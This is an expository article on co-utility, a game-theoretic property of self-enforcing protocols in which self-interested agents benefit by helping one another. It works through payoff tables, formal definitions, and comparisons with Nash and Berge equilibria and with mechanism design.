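# Co-utility: protocols in which self-interested agents gain by helping each other

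## The problem of getting selfish agents to follow shared rules

Co-utility is a property of protocols, which are sets of rules for what each participant in an interaction should do. Roughly, a protocol is co-utile when a self-interested participant does best by following the rules and helps the others by doing so. Josep Domingo-Ferrer, a computer scientist at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, Catalonia, has developed the idea with colleagues since 2015. They applied it first to privacy in peer-to-peer networks, where computers deal with each other directly without a central server, and later to machine learning.

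Co-utility researchers study how rules can hold among strangers when nobody enforces them. Most everyday rules are backed by a court, a bank or an employer, but two computers that meet once on the internet, anonymously and from different countries, often have no such enforcer. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *CO-UTILITY*, the record of the grant that funded much of the research, begins with the problem of "a global society without a common legal framework". It proposes designing transactions so that helping others is the best rational option even where charity does not arise by itself. *Co-utility*, a book by Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Soria-Comas, also gives an engineering reason to avoid a central enforcer, which is a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck.

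Some arrangements of this sort are very old. In *The Value of Self-Enforcing Protocols*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compares ways for two people to halve a cake. They can ask an impartial third person to cut it, or one can cut and the other can complain to a judge or a parent if the halves look unfair. If one cuts and the other chooses, they need no third person, because a cutter who cuts unevenly gets the smaller piece. Schneier calls this a self-enforcing protocol. Another example is the Greek tax on antiquities, under which the owner declared an object's value and the state could either accept the tax or buy the object at the declared price. An owner who understated the value therefore risked losing the object for a low price. Schneier notes that the chooser can still punch the cutter and take the whole cake, and that some schemes that stop a lone cheat fail when two people collude.

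### Games, strategies and equilibria

Game theory has terms for describing when a protocol enforces itself. An agent is a participant that chooses its own actions; in a network of equals it is also called a peer. A strategy is an agent's plan of action, which in the smallest games is a choice between two moves. Utility is a number expressing how good an outcome is by an agent's own preferences, and it can measure bandwidth or privacy as well as money. Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Soria-Comas (2016), in another paper titled *Co-utility*, require mutual help to be rational "even for purely selfish agents", which is harder to achieve than when agents care about each other.

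A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) is enough to introduce the main ideas. Bill owns a blue cap and would rather have a red one. Rose owns a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to give the cap away or keep it. Suppose each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 2. The payoffs are then as follows, with Bill's first in each cell:

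| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for him whatever she does, so it is his strictly dominant strategy, and the same reasoning applies to Rose. Both therefore keep and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by swapping.

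A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Write uᵢ for agent i's utility, sᵢ for its strategy and s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else. The condition, as Domingo-Ferrer (2011), in *Coprivacy*, gives it, is that for every agent i and every alternative strategy sᵢ′,

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ).

Here the others' strategies stay fixed, whereas dominance requires the inequality to hold for every possible combination of the others' strategies. When it holds strictly for every agent, the dominant strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium. This is true for Bill and Rose, whose only equilibrium is for both to keep.

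An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no alternative makes someone better off and no one worse off. If both people keep their caps, the outcome is not Pareto-optimal, because both would be better off swapping. The other three outcomes are all Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one person ends up with both caps and the other with none, so a Pareto-optimal outcome can still be unfair.

The cap game has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied game in game theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher are usually credited with discovering it; in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess, to explain the game to psychologists. The game shows that agents can each act rationally and still produce a result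 that is bad for all of them. Karl-Göran Mäler gave trade wars and excessive pollution as examples in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which John Nash shared.

Other games go wrong in other ways. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z* gives these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts rabbit |
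|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Hunts rabbit** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither hunter has a dominant strategy. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. The first is better for both hunters but requires trust. If one hunter believes the other will hunt the stag with probability p, hunting the stag yields 5p on average and hunting rabbits yields 4p + 2(1 − p), so the stag is the better choice only when p is above two thirds. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, describes this as a tension between risk and mutual benefit. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither hunter is tempted to cheat a partner who is known to be reliable.

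In the battle of the sexes, a wife prefers the opera and a husband prefers football, but each would rather go out together than alone. Domingo-Ferrer, Soria-Comas and Ciobotaru (2015), in *Co-Utility*, the paper that introduced the concept, write the payoffs as a > b > c. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0 the table is:

| | Husband: opera | Husband: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Wife: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
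| **Wife: football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both joint outings are Pareto-optimal equilibria, but the couple disagree about which is better. If a procedure chooses an equilibrium based on the preferences they report, one of them may gain by lying. In the 2015 paper's example, the procedure breaks ties in the wife's favour, which gives the husband a reason to lie. If he reports that he would go to the football even when she goes to the opera, going to the opera together no longer appears to be an equilibrium, and the procedure sends them both to the football. Problems of this kind motivated the paper's search for protocols that work without asking agents what they want.

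### The example of internet congestion control

The same paper's example of a rule that does not enforce itself comes from TCP, the protocol that governs most data transfer on the internet. A sender using TCP raises its transfer rate slowly until it detects congestion and then cuts the rate steeply. This keeps shared lines usable, but it depends on senders holding back. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob sending data through one router. Each can run an honest version of TCP, or a dishonest one that always transmits at full speed. The numbers stand for the bandwidth each gets:

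| | Bob honest | Bob dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice honest** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Alice dishonest** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that dishonesty is better whatever the other user does, which makes it a dominant strategy, and that two rational users will therefore both be dishonest. But under the payoffs in the table, dishonesty is only weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. Alice gets 3 instead of 2 by cheating if Bob is honest, but she gets 1 either way if he is dishonest.

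Because of the tie, every outcome except the one in which both users are honest is an equilibrium. If Alice is honest and Bob is dishonest, Alice gains nothing by switching, and Bob's payoff would fall from 3 to 2 if he switched. The same holds with the roles reversed, and neither user gains by switching when both are dishonest. The paper's main point still holds, because honest TCP is not self-enforcing on these numbers, but predicting that both users cheat requires the further assumption that agents avoid weakly dominated strategies. The two equilibria with one honest user are also Pareto-optimal, unlike the one in which both cheat. Lowering the lone honest user's payoff from 1 to 0 would remove the tie and make the table identical to the cap game.

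It is easy to overlook equilibria when payoffs are tied. Domingo-Ferrer did so in the 2011 paper, in a game where two users of a social network each decide whether to publish or hide one personal attribute. A user's score is the amount the other discloses divided by one plus the amount the user discloses. Each user gets 1/2 if both publish and 0 if both hide. If only one publishes, that user gets 0 and the other gets 1. The paper calls mutual hiding the only equilibrium, but the two outcomes where only one user publishes are also equilibria, because the publisher would still get 0 after switching to hiding and the hider would lose by publishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma weakened by ties, which is wrong when, as here, a lone cooperator gets the same as each of two defectors.

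A larger difficulty with the example is that TCP works. Engineers introduced congestion control after the internet suffered a congestion collapse in 1986, and it has run stably since, as *Architectural innovation* (2012) notes. An earlier game-theoretic analysis implied that users of a common TCP variant would switch congestion control off, but nobody observed the resulting collapse. *Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems* (2004) suggests that users may settle for being nearly optimal, in an ε-equilibrium, where no one could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. That is plausible for people who never touch their computer's network settings. With the Alice and Bob numbers, though, ε would have to be at least 1, half of what an honest pair gets, so the explanation works only if the real gain from cheating is much smaller than in the table.

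A different explanation is that agents interact repeatedly. *Architectural innovation* and *On incremental deployability* (2018) both model congestion control as a prisoner's dilemma repeated with no fixed end, in which users hold back as long as others do. Suppose Alice and Bob are honest until one of them cheats, after which both are always dishonest, and let δ be the probability that another round follows. If both stay honest, each can expect a total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who cheats gets 3 at once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more. Nash had pointed out this kind of equilibrium in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment.

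Conditional cooperation requires agents to meet again and be able to tell who cheated. Peers on an anonymous network may never meet again or be able to identify cheaters, so the one-shot table describes their interactions better. Much of the work on co-utility concerns such settings. It either looks for interactions in which helping benefits the helper in a single round or adds a reputation system, a public record of conduct that lets agents see how others behaved before.

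### Cooperation without binding agreements

Nash introduced the distinction between cooperative and non-cooperative games. A game is cooperative if the players can make agreements that something outside the game, such as contract law, will enforce, and non-cooperative if, in Mäler's words, "the parties cannot make binding agreements". The terms are misleading because the distinction has little to do with how kindly the players behave. If Bill and Rose could sign a contract to swap caps, their dilemma would disappear, and the remaining questions would be which groups form and how they divide the gains.

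Co-utility belongs mainly to non-cooperative game theory, although its subject is cooperation. *Book review* in Co-op News, a newspaper of the cooperative movement, found the idea reminiscent of cooperative game theory but noted that each agent acts on its own and keeps its own payoff, whereas members of a coalition would share theirs.

The word "mainly" is there because co-utility also concerns whether the result is good for the agents as a group, and individual incentives do not settle that. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), economists who study voting rules, give an example in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*. Three voters elect any candidate who gets at least two votes. Each voter likes two of the three candidates and detests the third, a different one for each voter, and all of them would rather elect nobody than elect all three. Voting sincerely is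 the best strategy for each voter alone, but if they all do so, every candidate gets two votes and is elected, which leaves every voter worse off than if nobody had voted. The economists observe that co-utility had so far required the right incentives only for individuals and had not dealt directly with groups that deviate together. Its concern with efficiency does touch the largest such group, which is all the agents.

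### From anonymous search to a general theory

The idea grew out of a practical problem in privacy. Search engines build profiles of their users from their queries, and in 2009 Domingo-Ferrer and three co-authors proposed a network whose members would submit queries for one another, so that no member's history would reveal that member's interests. It was not obvious why a selfish member would submit a stranger's query. A 2011 paper described a property that would give members a reason, "coprivacy", which holds when the best way for a peer to protect its own privacy is to help another peer protect theirs. Domingo-Ferrer thought worldwide legal enforcement of privacy "quite unrealistic" for decades to come and hoped that rational cooperation could protect it instead. The paper's existing example was Tor, an anonymous communication network in which each new user makes the others harder to identify.

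In February 2012 Domingo-Ferrer and Úrsula González-Nicolás published an analysis of the search network. According to the abstract, which the Spanish science news agency SINC reprinted in *Condiciones en las que los compañeros de archivos P2P se ayudan* (2012), the paper gives the conditions under which peers have a rational interest in helping each other.

Co-utility extends this from privacy to utility of any kind. The Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded $876,612 for a project of that name, which Domingo-Ferrer directed from September 2014 to August 2017. The foundation listed the grant under individual freedom and free markets. The project had wide ambitions, with findings that might one day extend to international trade and "even international solidarity". The founding paper appeared in 2015. By 2017 the group had also published on reputation systems, ridesharing, peer-to-peer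 loans and data anonymisation, and had held a first workshop in Tarragona in March 2016. The workshop led to the book *Co-utility*, edited by Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2018), which was published in July 2017 with a 2018 copyright date. Domingo-Ferrer wrote or co-wrote eight of its twelve chapters.

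## What makes a protocol co-utile

The founding 2015 paper by Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues builds co-utility on the broader idea of a self-enforcing protocol. The paper starts from a Bayesian game, in which each agent has private information, called its type. Here the type mainly concerns preferences. In the battle of the sexes, the husband's type is how much he values football, opera and his wife's company. If agent i has type tᵢ and plays strategy sᵢ, its utility uᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ, t₁, …, tₙ) can depend on everyone's strategies and types.

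A protocol takes an input from each agent and returns a strategy for each. It is self-enforcing if, for every possible set of inputs and every combination of types, the strategies it returns form an equilibrium of the game and

uᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ, t₁, …, tₙ) > 0 for every agent i.

The inequality is there because agents are free to stay out, and the paper sets the value of staying out at zero. Adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs to meet this convention does not change what the agent prefers, but the constant must be chosen with care. If Bill stays out of the cap game, he still has his own cap, which is worth 1 to him. Subtracting 1 from every payoff sets the value of staying out at zero and leaves Bill and Rose with 0 each when both keep their caps. "Both keep" is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a self-enforcing protocol in the 2015 sense.

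Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues leave open which kind of equilibrium the strategies must form. Game theorists have proposed many refinements of Nash equilibrium, which leave fewer solutions, but the paper favors a broad notion because a refinement may discard outcomes that the agents would prefer. Many games therefore have several equilibria, and the protocol has to select one.

### The trouble with asking agents what they want

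Picking an equilibrium is easy when preferences are public, because everyone can compute the equilibria and the protocol can specify one. If preferences are private, the designer can ask agents to report them. The 2015 paper calls the result a coordination protocol, which is a self-enforcing protocol that takes the agents' reported types as inputs and in which at least one agent's utility depends on what others report.

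The lying husband in the previous section shows the weakness of such protocols. Each spouse reports a best response to each choice the other could make, and the wife also ranks her responses. The procedure then selects the outcome she ranks highest among those that are equilibria according to the reports. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for her, but the husband can raise his payoff from 1 to 2 by lying.

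The husband's lie does limited damage here, because going to the football together really is an equilibrium. According to the paper, false reports can also produce outcomes that are not equilibria. The wife may be so fond of opera that she would rather go alone than join her husband at the football. If so, her honest report and his lie leave only one apparent equilibrium, in which she goes to the opera and he goes to the football. This is not an equilibrium of the real game, because he would rather join her. He gets 0, but would have got 1 by telling the truth. Let q be the probability he assigns to her being willing to join him at the football. Lying gives him 2q on average and honesty gives him 1, so he lies if q is above one half. The result therefore depends on his guess about her preferences, which the reports were meant to make unnecessary.

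Payments can sometimes make honesty an agent's best strategy. In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true valuation is then a dominant strategy. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues present this auction as a coordination protocol, although the losers get zero utility and the definition requires positive utility for every combination of types. They argue that each bidder might win and so has positive expected utility, but this is a weaker condition than their definition sets.

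For co-utile protocols, they instead excluded coordination protocols altogether. The drawback is that a rule that ignores preferences has to suit every type the agents might have. For example, "Always go to the football" is no longer self-enforcing if the wife might prefer to go to the opera alone. A designer who does not ask agents about their interests must therefore know a lot about those interests beforehand, and according to the paper, co-utile protocols are possible only "for a specific class of agent utilities".

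Part of the restriction is that the game must be what the paper calls co-utility-amenable. Agents may take turns in such a game, and no agent's utility depends on another agent's type:

uⱼ(s₁, …, sₙ, t₁, …, tᵢ, …, tₙ) = uⱼ(s₁, …, sₙ, t₁, …, tᵢ′, …, tₙ) whenever i ≠ j.

The battle of the sexes meets the condition if the husband cares where each of them goes but not whether his wife enjoys it. If he cared about her enjoyment, his utility would depend on her type, which the condition rules out. The condition also rules out the sale of a used car whose quality only the seller knows, because the car's value to the buyer depends on the seller's private information.

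### Strict and relaxed co-utility

The 2015 definitions of co-utility cover games with two agents. Let (s₁\*, s₂\*) be the strategies that a protocol assigns. The protocol must be self-enforcing, must not be a coordination protocol and must be for a co-utility-amenable game. It is strictly co-utile if, for both agents,

uᵢ(s₁\*, s₂\*, t₁, t₂) ≥ uᵢ(s₁, s₂, t₁, t₂)

for all strategies s₁ and s₂ and all types t₁ and t₂. It is relaxedly co-utile if the inequality holds for at least one of the two agents.

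The inequality resembles the condition for a Nash equilibrium but is much harder to satisfy. Nash's condition compares an agent's payoff only with what it could get by changing its own strategy. In this inequality both strategies vary, so the agent's payoff must be the highest it could get anywhere in the game, including in outcomes where the other agent behaves more generously. Under strict co-utility, both agents get their highest payoff at once. This comes close to the verbal definition that Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues give in the 2018 book chapter, in which each agent's best strategy is to help another agent reach that other agent's best outcome.

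Despite its name, strict co-utility allows ties. Suppose Alice can carry a message for Bob. If she carries it, both get a utility of 1. If she refuses, she still gets 1 and Bob gets 0. The rule "Alice carries the message" is strictly co-utile, since both agents get the most they can and Alice cannot gain by refusing. But she cannot lose by refusing either, so a purely selfish Alice has no reason to help. She would have a positive incentive only if helping gave her strictly more utility than refusing.

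### The three-condition definition

In 2017 Domingo-Ferrer, Martínez, Sánchez and Soria-Comas published a new definition in a journal paper, *Co-utility: self-enforcing protocols for the mutual benefit of participants*. Later work has mostly relied on it. Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, and Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón (2021), in *Circuit-Free General-Purpose Multi-Party Computation via Co-Utile Unlinkable Outsourcing*, restate it in the same terms. A protocol Π is co-utile if and only if:

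1. Π is self-enforcing;
2. each agent gets strictly more utility by taking part in Π than by not taking part;
3. no alternative protocol gives every agent at least as much utility and some agent strictly more.

This definition works for any number of agents. If relaxed co-utility required only one agent to get its highest payoff, it would mean little in a network of a thousand peers. The definition requires Pareto optimality instead, so no agent has to get its highest payoff.

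Making the comparison with staying out explicit matters when outsiders benefit from what the participants do. In federated learning, many peers train a shared model by sending updates computed on their private data. A peer that sends nothing may still be able to use the finished model, so staying out can be worth a lot, and its value depends on how many others contribute. The federated learning paper deals with this through reputation, which gradually falls when a peer stops contributing.

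The definition in the 2021 papers no longer excludes protocols that ask agents for their preferences, so agents can lie again. Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs. Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón say they cannot guarantee that rational parties will supply true inputs in every computation. If two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, lying makes little sense, because one who overstates her fortune and learns that she is "richer" still does not know whether she really is. In other computations, an undetectable lie could make the liar the only party to learn the correct result.

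The Pareto condition also depends on which alternatives count. If only self-enforcing protocols counted, mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma would satisfy the condition whenever it was better than staying out, because the game has no other equilibrium. Both 2021 papers describe the condition as Pareto optimality in the underlying game, so the comparison includes outcomes that selfish agents would not sustain. The conference slides *Computación segura multiparte coútil para cálculo de funciones arbitrarias* (Manjón and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) give a stronger condition, that no other protocol gives more utility to the agents as a group or to any particular agent. Read literally, this is strict co-utility extended to many agents, since each agent must already be getting the most utility that any protocol could give it.

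Researchers who apply the definition have given less attention to the Pareto condition than to the other conditions. The federated learning paper examines each participant's steps and argues that no participant would gain by deviating. It says it will also justify the Pareto condition there, but it does not compare its protocol with any alternative.

### The definitions in the standard games

The table below applies the three definitions to simple rules for the games from the previous section. Staying out is worth 0 except in the cap game, where it is worth 1. Two rows cover variants of the battle of the sexes. In one, the couple can also have dinner together, which is worth 1.5 to each. In the other, they choose between two operas. The wife values both at 2, while the husband values the first at 1 and the second at 1.5. In both variants, each spouse gets 0 if they go to different places.

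| Game and rule | Payoffs | Strict | Relaxed | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap game: both give | 2, 2 | no | no | no |
| Cap game: both keep | 1, 1 | no | no | no |
| Stag hunt: both hunt the stag | 5, 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Stag hunt: both hunt rabbits | 2, 2 | no | no | no |
| Battle of the sexes: always opera | 2, 1 | no | yes | yes |
| With dinner added: always dinner | 1.5, 1.5 | no | no | yes |
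| Two operas: always the first | 2, 1 | no | yes | no |
| Shared router: Alice dishonest, Bob honest | 3, 1 | no | yes | yes |

The cap game, like any one-shot prisoner's dilemma, has no co-utile protocol under any of the definitions. Its only equilibrium, "both keep", is neither Pareto-optimal nor the best outcome for either person.

To make cooperation co-utile here, a designer has to change the game, usually in this literature by adding a reward or a penalty. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes another way, in which the players send representatives with instructions that can refer to each other. Each player tells their representative to cooperate if the two players' instructions are identical and to defect otherwise. If Bill and Rose both write this, their representatives swap the caps and each person gets 2. If Bill writes anything else, Rose's representative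 keeps her cap and Bill gets at most 1. The pair of instructions is therefore an equilibrium. It is also better than staying out and Pareto-optimal, so it meets all three conditions. It fails both 2015 definitions, because Bill could still get 3 if Rose told her representative to give unconditionally. It also requires representatives who can read each other's instructions and are sure to carry out their own.

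The formal definition of relaxed co-utility does not require fairness, although the 2015 paper concludes that under it "everyone achieves at least a fair level of utility", and Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues describe a co-utile interaction on the project's grant page as one in which the others get "a fair share". In the battle of the sexes, "always opera" is relaxedly co-utile because the wife gets her maximum and the husband gets more than zero. The rule would still qualify if going to the opera with his wife were worth only 0.01 to him. "Always dinner" treats them equally but does not qualify, because neither gets the maximum of 2. Tossing a coin between opera and football gives each of them 1.5 on average and fails for the same reason.

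The three-condition definition is an improvement because dinner and the coin toss satisfy it. But "always opera" and "always football" satisfy it too, and it includes no criterion for choosing among the four. The designer has to choose, and the couple's conflict of interest becomes a disagreement over which protocol to adopt.

In the router game, the outcome in which only Alice cheats is an equilibrium because Bob gets 1 whether or not he cheats too. This outcome is relaxedly co-utile, since Alice's 3 is the most anyone can get. It also satisfies the three conditions, even though Alice gets three times as much bandwidth as Bob by breaking the rule meant to protect them both. Without the tie in Bob's payoffs, it would not be an equilibrium and would meet none of the definitions.

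Ties also limit the claim in *A co-utility approach to the mesh economy* (Turi, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2017) that every co-utile outcome is Pareto-optimal but not every Pareto-optimal outcome is co-utile. The second part is right, as swapping caps shows. The first part holds for strict co-utility and the three-condition definition, but not for relaxed co-utility. The rule "always the first opera" is relaxedly co-utile, yet going to the second would make the husband happier and leave the wife no worse off.

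### Doubt about the other agent

Hunting the stag together satisfies every definition, because 5 is the highest payoff either hunter can get. It is still risky for a hunter who thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to join in. The definitions don't include this probability. They establish only that following the protocol is best if the other agent follows it too, so a hunter who doubts the other may reasonably decline.

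Promises may not help. A hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits still wants the other to chase the stag, because the rabbit hunter then gets 4 instead of 2. Trustworthy and untrustworthy hunters alike would promise to hunt the stag, so the promise carries no information. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument about a version of the stag hunt and concluded that a signal for the efficient outcome was not self-enforcing, as Charness (1998) recounts in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*. By the 2015 paper's definition, the same outcome is self-enforcing because it is an equilibrium. The two claims are compatible because the definition takes the other hunter's compliance as given, while Aumann asked whether an agreement gives the hunters a reason to expect compliance. Some economists accept his logic but suspect that talking would bring people to the better outcome anyway.

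Taking turns is a more reliable remedy, and the 2015 paper allows for sequential games. Suppose the second hunter can see what the first is doing. Once the first goes after the stag, the second gets 5 by joining and 4 by catching rabbits. The first hunter can foresee this and expect 5 from the stag, compared with 2 if both hunt rabbits. The only remaining doubt is whether the second hunter will act on self-interest. Taking turns does not help in the cap game, because if Bill gives first, Rose still does better by keeping her own cap.

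Turi and colleagues treat doubt as a practical obstacle to co-utility. They find crowdsourcing co-utile without added incentives. For investment crowdfunding, where people put money into ventures online, they propose measures to neutralise fear and mistrust, which would make the market strictly co-utile. Their use of the term is more demanding than the 2015 definition, under which the stag hunt is strictly co-utile however much the hunters mistrust each other.

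A milder problem of expectations can arise even when neither agent is tempted to mislead the other. Suppose two agents each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if their choices differ. A is better for both, but an agent who expects the other to choose B should also choose B, so two rational agents may both choose B. A published protocol that recommends A can solve this without enforcement by giving each agent a reason to expect A from the other. An agent does better by choosing A if the probability that the other will choose A is above one third, so agents need less confidence in each other than they do in the stag hunt.

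### Harmony and conflict of interests

Strict co-utility has a simple consequence. Let Mᵢ be the highest utility agent i can get in any outcome of the game. A strictly co-utile outcome s\* must satisfy

u₁(s\*) = M₁ and u₂(s\*) = M₂.

So the game must contain a single outcome that is best for both agents. Neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy, so this outcome is an equilibrium, and no other outcome could make either agent better off, so it is also Pareto optimal. But this means the agents have no conflict over the final outcome for the protocol to resolve. Strict co-utility requires their interests to agree already, and if no outcome is best for everyone, no choice of rules within the same game can create one. Agents may still not realise that their interests agree. For example, someone asked to submit a stranger's search query may not realise that doing so also hides their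 own interests, and a protocol can make use of that fact.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, measure how far players' interests coincide. They split a two-person game into a cooperative and a competitive component, assuming that players can transfer utility to each other, as they can money. If an outcome gives the players x and y, the cooperative component gives each of them (x + y)/2. The competitive component gives the first player (x − y)/2 and the second player (y − x)/2.

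Suppose Rose gives her cap away. If Bill gives his away too, instead of keeping it, his cooperative component rises from 1.5 to 2, but his competitive component falls from 1.5 to 0, so he loses 1 overall. In the stag hunt, if the other hunter goes for the stag, joining in raises the cooperative component from 2 to 5 and lowers the competitive one from 2 to 0, a net gain of 1. If the other hunts rabbits, going for the stag leaves the cooperative component at 2 and lowers the competitive one from 0 to −2, so a hunter who pursues the stag alone loses, even though both hunters have the same favourite outcome. In the battle of the sexes, the cooperative component is 1.5 for either joint outing and 0 for going separately. The couple's disagreement about where to go lies entirely in the competitive component, worth half a point to each.

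Harmony also protects an agreement against groups, because if every agent already has its maximum, no group can make any of its members better off by deviating. The three conditions do not give this protection. Suppose three people each name a way to divide six coins, and any division that at least two of them name takes effect. A protocol tells all three to name the division that gives each person two coins. No one can change the result alone, everyone gets more than nothing, and nobody can gain unless someone else loses, so the protocol is co-utile. But any two of them can agree to take three coins each and leave the third person with none.

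*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) addresses this problem for exchanges of goods without a trusted third party. It defines a protocol as safe if no alliance can wrong another agent without also wronging one of its own members. The six-coin protocol is not safe by this standard. The strictly co-utile rule under which Alice carries Bob's message is also unsafe if a single agent counts as an alliance, because Alice can refuse without losing anything. A rational and malicious agent would have no reason to follow that rule.

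## How co-utility differs from older ideas of mutual benefit

Game theorists formally described mutual help long before 2015. The Berge equilibrium is the closest to co-utility in wording. In it, each agent's partners are already doing the best they can for that agent. The mathematician Claude Berge sketched the idea in 1957. Colman, Körner and colleagues suggest in *Mutual support in games* (2011) that a dismissive review in an economics journal contributed to its long neglect.

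### Berge equilibrium

Let s\* be the strategies the agents have chosen. They form a Berge equilibrium if, for every agent i and every combination s₋ᵢ that the others could have chosen instead,

uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(s\*).

Nash's condition keeps the others' strategies fixed and varies the agent's own. Berge's condition keeps the agent's own strategy fixed and varies the others'.

In the cap game, "both give" is a Berge equilibrium. If Bill gives his cap away, Rose does best for him by giving him hers, which leaves him with 2 instead of 0, and the same holds in reverse. But the swap is not self-enforcing, because Bill would get 3 by keeping his cap. "Both keep", the game's only Nash equilibrium, is not a Berge equilibrium, because either person could raise the other's payoff from 1 to 3 by giving.

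Colman and colleagues prove that the Berge equilibria of any two-person game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the same game with the players' payoffs swapped. If Bill and Rose swapped payoffs, giving would be a dominant strategy for both. Colman and colleagues therefore interpret Berge equilibrium as the result of altruism, with each player trying to maximise the other's payoff. They cite an experiment in which this kind of altruism occurred. Participants in a prisoner's dilemma knew that the other player had already defected. Nobody in the control group cooperated, but 45% of participants cooperated when the experimenters had made them feel empathy for the other player.

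For larger groups, they give a three-person dilemma. Each person receives 3 for cooperating or 5 for defecting, and everyone loses 1 for each defector in the group. If all cooperate, each gets 3. A lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other two with 2 each, and if all defect, each gets 2. More generally, if cooperating pays c, defecting pays d and each defector costs everyone e, a group of n people faces this dilemma whenever

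1 < (d − c)/e < n.

In every such game, joint cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium and joint defection the only Nash equilibrium.

Mutual altruism can also make everyone worse off. Suppose Bill and Rose each already own the cap they prefer, and value it at 2 and the other's at 1. Giving their caps to each other is still a Berge equilibrium, because someone who has given a cap away is better off receiving one than having none. But it leaves them with 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would have had if both had been selfish.

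Some games have no Berge equilibrium. If one housemate wants the two bedrooms to be the same colour and the other wants them to differ, then whatever the colours, one of them is unhappy and the other could help by repainting.

A stricter version, the Berge–Vaisman equilibrium, also requires each player to get at least as much as they could guarantee themselves alone. Colman and colleagues write that a selfish player could not then gain by defecting. The cap game is a counterexample. The swap meets the extra requirement, because Bill can guarantee himself only 1, by keeping his cap. But he would still gain by defecting, since he gets 3 if he keeps his cap while Rose gives hers.

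Every strictly co-utile outcome is both a Nash equilibrium and a Berge equilibrium, because each agent already gets its highest possible payoff and no change of strategy by anyone can raise it. But an outcome can be both kinds of equilibrium without being strictly co-utile. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. "Both choose B" is a Nash and a Berge equilibrium, since either agent would reduce both payoffs to 0 by switching alone. It is not strictly co-utile, because both agents could have had 2, and it fails the three-condition definition for the same reason.

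The weaker forms of co-utility do not imply Berge's condition. When Alice cheats on the shared router and Bob does not, the outcome is relaxedly co-utile and meets the three conditions, but Alice could raise Bob's bandwidth from 1 to 2 by becoming honest.

Co-utility also treats altruism differently, since an agent's utility already reflects whatever the agent cares about. If Bill and Rose cared only about each other's payoffs, Bill's utility would be Rose's payoff and vice versa, so swapping caps would be self-enforcing. Berge equilibrium describes how such people would act, but co-utility researchers look for protocols that don't require this kind of altruism.

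### Mechanism design

Mechanism designers start with a goal and look for a game whose equilibria achieve it. A standard example is the Vickrey auction, where the goal is to give an object to whoever values it most, although the seller does not know the bidders' valuations. Suppose Alice values the object at 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, she wins with any bid above 7, pays 7 and gains 3, so bidding less than 10 cannot lower her price and may lose her the object. If the highest rival bid is 12, she can win only by paying 12 and losing 2. Bidding 10 is therefore never worse than any other bid.

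In the 2015 paper, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that mechanism designers aim for a socially desirable outcome, whereas a self-enforcing protocol only has to give each agent enough utility to take part. They conclude that self-enforcing protocols have "a broader field of application".

This conclusion is hard to defend. The Nobel Prize website's introduction, *Mechanism design theory*, lists profit, fairness and a sound environment among the possible goals, alongside social welfare. A designer could also aim for any outcome that gives everyone a reason to take part. Participation constraints, which require that no agent lose by taking part, are a standard tool of the field. The claim is also about self-enforcing protocols in general, and only a small share of these are co-utile. Since 2017 the definition of co-utility has included Pareto optimality, which is itself a social goal.

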